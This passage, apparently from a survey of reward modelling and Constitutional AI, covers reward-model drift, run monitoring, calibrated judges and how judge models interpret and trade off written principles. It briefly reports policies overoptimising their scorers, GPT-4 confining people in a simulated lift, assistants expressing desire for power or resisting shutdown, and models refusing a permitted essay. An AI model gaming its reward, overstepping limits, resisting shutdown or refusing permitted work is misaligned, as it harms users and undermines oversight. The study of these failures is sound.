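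With the scorer frozen, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy changed. The policy also lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark of how faithfully images follow their prompts. The images were still varied and plausible, but a white truck had become a van, and a cat that should have been looking out of the window faced the viewer. When the scorer shared the policy's changing weights, the policy lost 9.4 points. The scorer also got worse at judging a fixed set of good and bad images, and its chance of ranking the good one higher fell from 81% to 63%.

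Chen and Pan then retrained the scorer between five rounds of policy training, using current images and the scorer's own labels for them. Agreement recovered briefly after each retraining, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Under the covariate-shift argument, retraining needs current responses with correct labels. The images were current, but their labels came from the same scorer that had misjudged them.

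The researchers froze the scorer early in training. Replacing its score with the outside panel's for one image in sixteen changed the outcome.

| Reward | GenEval | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 0 |
| Locked scorer only | 44.9 | −0.52 |
| Panel on 1 image in 16 | 54.4 | +0.12 |
| Panel on every image | 51.5 | +1.39 |

Training on the panel alone raised the panel's own score the most but raised GenEval much less, so the policy seems to have overoptimised the panel too. The best version, which reached 60.2, still used the panel for one image in sixteen, but it picked the images whose scores looked most inflated and judged each image at several levels of added noise.

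We shouldn't expect the same numbers for text, but a reward model for language agents can also improve during training if something outside it corrects its labels. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on tasks whose final outcome a program can check. A reward model votes +1 or −1 on each step several times. The step's value is the outcome, also +1 or −1, plus the average vote, and each vote earns the step's value multiplied by the vote. Suppose a task succeeds and two of three votes on a step are favourable. The step's value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so each favourable vote earns 4/3 and the unfavourable one loses 4/3. If the task fails, the value is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, so each favourable vote loses 2/3 and the unfavourable one earns 2/3. Because the average vote is never larger in size than the outcome, the reward model is never rewarded for a vote that contradicts the outcome.

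On computer-use tasks, the reward model's accuracy at judging steps rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, and to 91.3% when the system also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks. The rule wrongly penalises approval of a good step in a task that failed for some other reason, but on average, learning from task outcomes evidently helped the reward model's accuracy more than it hurt it.

### Judges that know how sure they are

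Another approach is to start with a calibrated judge as the scorer. When a calibrated judge gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked whether such a judge stays calibrated while a policy trains against it. Their employer, FuturixAI, makes the judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text.

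The judge sees a mathematics problem and a response, and estimates the probability p that the final answer is correct. The researchers put the options in both orders and average the results, because judges often favour an option for its position. They then adjust the probability with two numbers, fitted once on 1,024 labelled answers from other models:

r = σ(1.036 · ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

The adjustment turns a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. It stayed fixed while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps. An answer key showed whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was right, but the judge had no access to the key.

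The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. To measure calibration more closely, the researchers grouped the answers into ten bands by reward and averaged the gap between reward and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training with the ordinary judge raised it to 75.5%, but each method was run only once, so the 1.3-point difference could be chance.

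Even within mathematics, the calibrated judge overestimated accuracy on problems that the policy mostly failed. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The researchers had fitted the adjustment on answers of mixed difficulty, and it did not suit a set with so few correct answers. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct. Adjusting the judge with a hundred labelled code answers cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, so a small local correction helps but does not eliminate the error.

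Developers can make the same measurement on questions without an answer key by checking whether raters approve of 80% of the responses scored 0.8. They don't need many raters per response, since the check averages over hundreds of responses. The favourable result may not carry over, however. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy and may have been able to solve many of the problems itself, which gives it a kind of evidence that it can't have about a piece of advice or a short story. On two benchmarks of preferences between responses, a conventional reward model gave more accurate probabilities than this judge.

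An answer key also helps researchers interpret longer answers. The policy's answers grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens under the calibrated reward. They grew just as much when the reward came from the answer key, so Agnihotri and Kapoor could conclude that the policy was learning to reason at greater length. Essays have no answer key, so if a policy's essays grew by a quarter, researchers couldn't use this comparison to tell whether the extra length was substance or padding.

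### Ensembles and constant relabelling

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose disagreement can be used as a sign that their scores are unreliable. Suppose three models score response A at 2, 2 and 2, and response B at 5, 4 and −1. The average favours B, while the lowest score favours A, which no model scores badly. Training on the lowest score is more cautious. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaging the models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one when the reward models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data. Neither method detects an error that all the models share.

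Disagreement among scoring networks can also help identify which labels to collect. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 small scoring networks to one reward model. For each prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy generated sixteen responses, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the networks disagreed most about the likely winner. For a question about the sentiment of a passage, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

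This was online RLHF, which updates both the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons, here 64, so the reward model always learns from recent responses. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a policy trained with 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a thousandfold, with a million labels matching a billion, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond their 200,000 training prompts. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn to score well with the simulator but could not reveal any fault in the simulator's judgment.

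Constant relabelling also failed in earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then collapsed despite fresh labels. An outdated reward model therefore cannot be the only cause of decline. Asghari and colleagues fixed the collapse by changing the policy's update slightly. If the reward model gives a response an 80% chance of beating its rival, the original update pushes the response up with strength 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the rival down with the same strength. They added a small positive constant to both pushes. A constant of 0.05, for example, would make them +0.35 and −0.25. This plausibly helps because pushing responses down can move probability to unjudged ones, as in DPO.

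### How to monitor a run

A developer can build a monitoring routine from these results. The thresholds below are proposals, since none of these studies tested a stopping rule on open-ended text.

The routine needs a fixed set of prompts that the policy never trains on, and evaluators whose judgments are not used in training. Human raters are the best choice. A judge model from a different developer is cheaper, and raters can check some of its judgments. If the judge model's scores become part of the reward, they are no longer independent, as the image experiment with the outside panel shows.

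Wolf and colleagues checked the policy twenty times in 6,000 steps. It is better to space the checks by distance from the starting policy (√KL) than by steps, because policies of different sizes can peak at very different steps. The developer should save every checkpoint and trust the latest one that passed its check.

Each check needs two batches of human labels. The first measures progress: the new checkpoint and the trusted one answer the same randomly chosen prompts, and raters pick the better response without knowing which checkpoint wrote it. The second is for retraining the reward model. It contains pairs of current responses on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, along with some of the highest-scoring responses. The two batches must stay separate because pairs chosen for their difficulty would make the reward model look less accurate than it is.

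Raw rewards have no natural unit, but the Bradley-Terry model converts them into a predicted win rate, the average of σ(r(x, new) − r(x, trusted)) over the prompts. The gap used to decide when to stop the run is this predicted win rate minus the raters' actual win rate, in percentage points. With 400 comparisons, the actual win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the change in the gap between two checks has a margin of about 7.

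Suppose the gap was 3 points at the first check. Later, the reward model predicts that the new checkpoint will win 75% of comparisons, but raters prefer it in only 62%. The gap has grown to 13 points, more than chance would explain. The policy is still improving, but the reward model has begun to overstate the improvement. A constant gap matters less, as the steady gap of 0.04 to 0.06 in the mathematics experiment suggests.

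| Result at two checks in a row | Action |
|---|---|
| Gap within 7 points of its first value, raters prefer the new checkpoint | Continue |
| Gap more than 7 points above its first value | Pause, and retrain the reward model on all labels so far |
| Win rate indistinguishable from 50% while the reward rises | End the run, and keep the trusted checkpoint |
| Win rate below 45% | Stop at once, and return to the trusted checkpoint |

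Chen and Pan set their limit in a similar way. They estimated how much the outside panel's average score would vary by chance for the untrained generator, and counted only a larger decline as real. The limit was 0.17, on a scale where each scorer's results had a standard deviation of 1. They used it to assess finished runs.

Requiring two bad results in a row reduces false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of raising one, twenty independent checks would interrupt about 64% of healthy runs at least once, compared with less than 5% under the two-in-a-row rule. The rule also delays intervention by one check, and the policy keeps training in the meantime, so checks should be closer together where a bad checkpoint would do serious harm. At 400 comparisons each, twenty checks take 8,000 labels, not counting those for retraining.

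## Why do judges apply the same written principle differently?

Even without drift, a reward model is only as good as its labels, and in Constitutional AI many labels depend on how a judge model interprets a written principle. Two judge models can apply the same principle to the same response and reach opposite verdicts that are both defensible. This interpretive ambiguity arises even when there is only a single short rule and no other rule to conflict with it.

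Suppose the rule is "minimise harm". A user whose roof still leaks asks for help with an online review of her builder, and the policy writes an accurate review that names him and calls his work dangerous. A judge that counts only physical harm will pass the review, but one that also counts emotional and reputational harm may fail it. The rule's author never specified its scope, meaning which harms count, whose harm matters, and which requests it covers.

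Suppose the principle's author adds that damage to a reputation counts as harm. The judges may still disagree, because nobody has fixed how much damage to a builder's reputation is too much. This is vagueness, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes from a choice between separate meanings. "Tall" has only one meaning when it describes a person, but no exact height makes a person tall. A definition can settle which harms count, but settling how much is too much takes a threshold or a set of decided cases.

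When a principle's wording leaves a question open, a judge model uses the reading that its training made most likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model's training data to the precedents that guide a human judge. Models trained on different data have in effect studied different precedents, so they can read the same principle differently.

One model can also change how it interprets a principle partway through a conversation. He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After learning that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it released them on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

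### How much do judges disagree?

He and colleagues measure disagreement with Shannon entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y on a case, the disagreement on that case is

D = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats. It is 0 when all five judges agree, −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50 when they split 4 to 1, and 0.67 when they split 3 to 2. The maximum for a yes-or-no verdict is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so one dissenter among five produces 72% of it. The figures in the study must be in bits, because a yes-or-no verdict can't reach the study's cut-off of 0.9 in nats. In bits, the maximum is 1 and the two splits give 0.72 and 0.97.

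The researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The originals were instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers reworded them as requirements for a single response. For example, an instruction to choose the response that most encourages freedom became a requirement that the response encourage freedom. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, then judged 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot.

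For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Two of these rules divided the panel in more than 85% of conversations. One required the response to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Some of this disagreement is probably random error. If each of five judges independently made mistakes on 10% of cases, the panel would be divided on 41% of them even under a perfectly clear rule. For the panel to be divided on 85%, each judge would have to be wrong about a third of the time. Random error is therefore a poor explanation for the two most disputed rules, but it could explain much of the disagreement on a rule that divides the panel in 45% of cases.

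The rewording may also have created disagreement. Few people talk to an assistant about universal equality. A judge asked which of two muffin recipes better supports equality can split its probability evenly between them, but if asked whether one recipe "clearly recognises" a right to equality, it must choose between a literal no and a charitable yes. Constitutional AI uses comparisons, so its judges may disagree less often than this panel did.

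A developer who uses only one judge model won't see this disagreement. Training follows that model's reading of the constitution, and a different judge model might have produced a different assistant from the same constitution. This last point is an inference, because He and colleagues compared verdicts but did not train assistants under different judges.

### Broad and narrow defaults

To find each model's default reading, the researchers collected three verdicts on every case: one after telling the model to read the rule broadly, according to its purpose, one after telling it to read narrowly, according to its wording, and one with no instruction on how to read. They kept the cases in which the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, and checked which one the verdict without instructions matched. For example, if a model fails the builder's review under the broad instruction,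 passes it under the narrow one, and fails it without instruction, its default in that case is broad. A broad match scored +1 and a narrow match −1, so a model that reads broadly in 70% of these cases would average 0.4.

On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings, some more strongly than others, but this varied by rule. Most models gave a narrow reading to a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other harms, and to another against offending non-western cultural traditions. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks and for one about supporting life, liberty and personal security.

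A judge that reads terms broadly by default can be harsh under one rule and lenient under another. A broad reading of "harm" means more responses violate a ban on harm, while a broad reading of "supporting liberty" means more responses satisfy a duty to support it. A developer therefore can't correct the habit just by telling the judge to be stricter.

### Telling judges how to read

Courts face a similar problem, and lawyers have developed canons of interpretation, or rules for reading rules. He and colleagues adapted 12 interpretive strategies from legal practice. Two were the broad and narrow readings, and the others were more specific, such as giving general terms their full general meaning or refusing to extend a rule to a case that its author left out. The researchers gave all five judges the same strategy and measured whether their verdicts moved closer together.

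To save computation, they did this only for the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. Judges with no strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy under each rule. Many strategies improved results for the rule about minimising unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

So a shared strategy often helps, but the choice of strategy matters. He and colleagues argue that allowing fewer strategies can't increase entropy if judges follow them correctly, because there are fewer readings to choose from. This is true when only one strategy remains and every judge applies it in the same way, but not in general. Suppose 10 of the 12 strategies imply that the builder's review complies and two imply that it doesn't, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the developer then allows only four strategies,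 including the two that imply it doesn't comply, the split becomes 2 to 2 and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

### Rewriting the rule

The alternative is to change the rule instead of the judges. To test this, the researchers simulated 12 interpreters by running one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, under each of the 12 strategies. They again used the five most disputed rules, this time based on disagreement among the 12 strategies. None of these rules had been in the first set.

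A smaller model rewrote each rule in a loop. In each round, it was given three conversations on which the interpreters were badly split and generated ten new wordings. The judge model tested these on a separate set of disputed conversations, and the wording with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The loop stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round lowered the average entropy by less than 0.01. A conversation counted as disputed if its entropy was at least 0.9 bits, which requires at least four dissenters out of 12.

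In a second version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with reinforcement learning. Its reward was a weighted sum of two scores, one for agreement between the interpreters and one for staying close to the original text. They then measured the entropy of the best rewrites on 5,000 conversations that neither version had used.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Average entropy before | After |
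|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks" and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
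| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement was already modest before the rewrites. Even the worst rule averaged no more than 0.41 bits of entropy, which is what one dissenter among 12 in every conversation would produce. The rewrites still removed between 72% and 95% of the entropy. Rules that caused less disagreement to begin with have less room for improvement.

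In the first three rows, a duty became a prohibition. A strict reader could fail a muffin recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but every reader would pass it under the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the improvement may therefore come from clarifying how the rule applies to conversations unrelated to its subject. This is useful, but it doesn't settle the harder question of what counts as cruelty or privacy. The change also has a drawback, because an assistant that answers a question about slavery with studied neutrality could satisfy the new rule but not the old one.

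Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected rewrites. But they compared sentences outside of conversations, and a small change of wording can matter more in some conversations than it appears to in isolation. Low entropy can also mean that nearly every response passes a rule or nearly every response fails it, which provides little signal for training.

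### Do clearer rules bring judges closer to people?

He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still not match what the rule's author intended. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a closely related remedy against human ratings, using scoring guidelines for summaries and conversations instead of safety principles. They identified the clauses on which judge models disagreed and had a model clarify them without seeing human labels.

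The panel of judges had three Claude models, one GPT-6 model and one Gemini model. The researchers split the guidelines into 75 clauses, and every judge gave a pass or fail on each clause for a sample of responses. The researchers then ranked the clauses by how often judges disagreed, across all ten pairs of judges. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses once, after seeing the judges' explanations. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses the same way in a separate version of the guidelines.

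Krippendorff's α measures agreement between judges, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, clarifying the disputed clauses raised α from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control clauses hardly changed α, so the procedure had found the clauses that were dividing the judges.

The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change after the edits. Han and Kim measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. Before the edits, τ was 0.501, which means that, ignoring ties, the judges and the experts put about three-quarters of pairs in the same order. The estimated change was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so the data are consistent with a small gain or a somewhat larger loss.

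On the other two datasets, medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement met the researchers' preset standard for improvement. The medical result is weak evidence against the method because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after the disputed clauses were clarified than after the control clauses were rewritten, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

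The rule about harm shows how consensus can differ from correctness. Suppose the rule's author meant it to cover reputational harm, and 30 of 100 responses cause only that kind of harm. Five judges grade the other 70 correctly. Three of them read the rule broadly and fail the 30, while the other two read it narrowly and pass them.

| | Average entropy (nats) | Average accuracy of a judge | Accuracy of the majority vote |
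|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0.20 | 88% | 100% |
| "Harm means physical injury" | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| "Harm includes damage to reputation" | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both clarifications produce perfect agreement, but one makes the judges worse than they were under the original rule. The verdicts alone can't show which clarification is right, because that depends on what the rule's author meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide how to clarify them. People may also disagree, as raters do about what "helpful" means, but their disagreement at least shows that the question is open.

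A wrong consensus also does more damage in training than a split, because unanimous labels make the reward model confident about the wrong reading.

Judges can also misapply a clause they have understood. One medical criterion passes a response only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. The negative wording had apparently led it to report that the failure condition was met. The remedy here is to restate the criterion positively or change the output format, since a better definition of "follow-up question" would not help.

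### Ambiguity that a verdict hides

A judge that must answer yes or no can't show that it nearly gave the opposite answer. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, address this with a measure called DELTA. It asks each rater two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and no gets a judgment of x = 1, a rater who answers no and yes gets x = 0, and a rater who gives the same answer to both gets x = 0.5. Such a rater might, for example, find that a rule neither permits nor prohibits the case. If x̄ is the average across raters, the ambiguity of the case is

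d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

and the score of the rule is the average of d over all cases. When every rater is decided, d behaves much like entropy in bits. A split of 4 to 1 gives 0.64, and 3 to 2 gives 0.96.

The score is also the sum of two parts, one for indecision within raters and one for differences between them. Suppose two raters decide that the builder's review is permitted, two decide that it is prohibited, and one can't tell. Then x̄ = 0.5 and d = 1, of which 0.2 comes from the undecided rater and 0.8 from disagreement among the other four. If all five can't tell, d is still 1, but all of it comes from indecision. The first result suggests that the rule's author has to choose between two readings, while the second suggests that the rule doesn't address the case. If the five undecided raters were forced to give a verdict and all guessed the same way, plain entropy would miss their indecision.

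To avoid recruiting people for every rule, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 invent difficult cases and a varied set of stakeholders, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each case from each stakeholder's point of view. They compared the results with human judgments on 20 university speech policies. Thirty people, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy using cases based on 20 real campus controversies. The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, which is high enough to help choose which rules to examine first but not to replace human raters.

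Asking a model how ambiguous a rule is worked much worse than DELTA. The researchers built a set of policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, whose decisive-sounding wording hid real disagreement. Direct ratings ranked them in almost the reverse of the correct order. The policies were designed to mislead direct ratings, and DELTA might fail on a set designed to mislead it. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a rule is clear should test it on cases instead of asking a model for an opinion of its wording.

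Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one without revealing that there was a choice. When a court settles the meaning of a term, it gives reasons, and others can appeal its decision. A model gives its answer to very many users at once, often in a confident tone, and usually nobody can contest the meaning it chose.

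They criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise, arguing that if judge models disagree about humanity's benefit in 85% of cases, the rule leaves the models to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. The models would still be making that choice if they all agreed, but nobody would notice it.

The 85% figure is weaker support for this than it looks. Many of those conversations probably had little to do with humanity's benefit, so judges may have been disagreeing about how to apply the rule to an irrelevant topic. The study has better evidence for the second part of the argument. The rules about minimising threats and long-term risks to humanity were among the five on which the 12 strategies disagreed most, but not among the five on which the five models disagreed most. So different ways of reading a rule can lead to different judgments even where models with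 similar defaults agree more closely.

Even when labels record how judges split, training with a small β can turn a 60/40 majority into near-uniform behaviour. If the developer wants the assistant to acknowledge both readings, the training data must include responses that do so, and the judges must prefer them.

### How specific should a principle be?

Clear, specific rules are easier to apply consistently, but lawmakers often choose broad wording because they can't foresee every case. A rule that banned only physical harm would have given no guidance when people began using chatbots to write false accusations about their neighbours. He and colleagues accept this trade-off but point out that broad laws work alongside courts, precedents and appeals, which Constitutional AI lacks.

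Two findings about public opinion give little reason to expect that people with different values would be more likely to accept a vaguer constitution. Dong and colleagues found that, in public online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win more support from both opposing groups. In a separate British experiment on political questions, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements, while opposition hardly changed. Both findings are correlations, and the statements weren't AI principles.

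The best experimental support for broad principles comes from an older paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). Kundu, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on specific principles against five traits, including a stated desire for power and for self-preservation, and another on general principles that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". The general model was only slightly worse at giving low scores to responses that expressed the five traits, although its principles never named them.

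The Anthropic team then used the general reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter assistant. Human raters found it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, and it expressed less desire for power. Only the largest models generalised well from the short principle, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

This result is compatible with the high entropy of rules about humanity's benefit. An assistant that says it would use force to avoid being shut down fails under nearly any reading of "best for humanity". Tests made of such cases show that a broad principle can work, but they provide little evidence about the builder's review, where readings diverge. The experiment also didn't compare how different judge models read the principle. Kundu and colleagues warned that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions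 to an opaque model.

More recent documents are meant to guide judgment without listing every case. Claude's 2026 constitution, for example, gives reasons for the behaviour it describes. He et al. had noted that the earlier lists had no equivalent of legislative history, the record of drafts and debates that helps a court work out a law's purpose. Written reasons could partly fill that gap. If the stated reason for a harm rule is to protect people from unfair injury, a judge has grounds to pass an accurate review and fail a false one. Their experiments used single-sentence rules, so they don't show how much such explanations reduce disagreement.

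OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec also relies more on judgment. OpenAI wants models to handle situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update removed most of the detailed style rules. One of the five values is minimising harm, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of an action's foreseeable consequences, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). This covers more than physical injury. A bad review of a builder, for example, has two foreseeable consequences, lost business for the builder and a warning to future customers, and the definition alone doesn't show how to weigh one against the other.

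The document describes two opposite ways of misreading an instruction. A model can follow it too literally, or it can decide privately what someone "really" wants, which "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The remedy is to raise overlooked consequences with the user and leave the decision to them. In the builder's case, the assistant could write the review and mention that a date and photographs would make the claim easier to defend. But a judge model labelling training data usually can't ask the author of a principle what they meant.

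凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes its discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but complains that it adds many examples whose answers several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgment, because an example that comes out the same way under every reasonable reading can't show which reading the author intended. The builder's review, with a verdict and a sentence of explanation, would narrow the meaning of "minimise harm" more than another example of refusing to help with a bomb.

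## What happens when several principles apply at once?

Even if every judge read "minimise harm" the same way, other principles would still apply to the review of the builder. A constitution may also ask the assistant to help its user, tell the truth and treat people fairly, and a response can do well on one of these and badly on another. Whoever supplies the label, whether a rater or a judge model, then has to decide which principle counts for more. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with a judge's discretion in court.

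One way to measure whether principles agree is to take each one separately and ask which of two responses follows it better. A principle may favour one response or neither. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They are in conflict if at least one favours each response, and indifferent if none favours either.

In one pair from the study, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. Response A asks whether it would help to understand how belief in God can be good for the friend. Response B asks how the user wants to persuade them. "Balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favour A, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favour B. The principles don't settle which response is better, so the label depends on who is labelling. The human rater and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose A, and DeepSeek-V3 chose B. A reward model trained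 on the human rater's label learns an unwritten rule that caution takes priority over obedience in cases like this.

Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from a project on writing constitutions with public input and had GPT-4o judge which response each principle favored. In two public datasets of safety comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. This share depends on the list of principles. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts, and making principles narrower reduces conflicts but also means they apply less often.

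When there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own idea of what was harmful. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons, so ordinary differences between raters could produce a figure of this size. GPT-4o judged which response each principle favored, and it may have made some mistakes. Its own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus was based on its judgments.

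Conflicts reveal how a rater ranks the principles. For every two principles, the researchers counted how often the label sided with each when they disagreed. They then gave each principle c a weight w_c, so that

P(label sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. In HH-RLHF, the raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about harmlessness. No principle prevailed in every conflict, so the raters treated none as an absolute limit.

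Reward models learned much of this ranking. Two that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of principle pairs differently from the raters, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. The policies trained against these reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than before RLHF. This may be weak evidence that RLHF failed to pass the raters' priorities on to the policies, because in the test they had to choose between two given responses, which RLHF had not trained them to do. One policy went against the consensus in 67% of cases, more often than chance, so its ranking may reveal little about the responses it writes.

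### Can any response satisfy the whole text?

Some conflicts are worse than a missing order of priority because every available response breaks a rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such cases in OpenAI's Model Spec. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a user request for each pair that set the two values against each other. They also generated versions in which the user favours one value. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. After filtering, they had more than 300,000 different trade-offs.

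Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored every answer on both values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. A request's disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divides the models more. If six answers score 2 and the other six score 5, the disagreement is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

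Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the full Model Spec and checked the five OpenAI models' answers against it. An answer failed if at least two judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

On some requests, five models from one company all broke the specification, but their answers differed widely. Shared training doesn't easily explain this, because it should make the models fail in the same way. If one model complies with a request, another refuses it, and both break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues often found this with requests for information that could serve research or cause harm. Providing the information broke a safety restriction, and refusing broke the rule to "assume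 best intentions".

A rough calculation supports a common cause for the failures. In a sample of 1,000 requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one model failed on 82.1% and all five failed on 5.1%. If the models failed independently and equally often, the 82.1% would imply a failure rate of 29% per answer, and all five would fail together on only 0.2% of requests. Something about particular requests therefore makes every answer likely to fail. The cause could be a contradiction in the text or a judge that applies one rule so strictly that no answer would pass.

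When models give similar answers, their shared failure is weaker evidence that the text is flawed. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The Model Spec tells models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between this instruction and the principle of factual accuracy. But if the tobacco example applies here too, writing the essay would have complied with the Model Spec, and the models are at fault.

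The specification can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When asked how to make weapons for self-defence, the OpenAI models all declined to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer, so a reward based on compliance alone would not favour the more useful ones.

The judges agreed only moderately. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%, and two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average. If they had flagged answers at random at the average rate of 40%, they would have agreed 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.42. The shared failure rate therefore depends heavily on how the three verdicts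 are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models fail on 49.4% of the most divisive requests instead of 9.7%.

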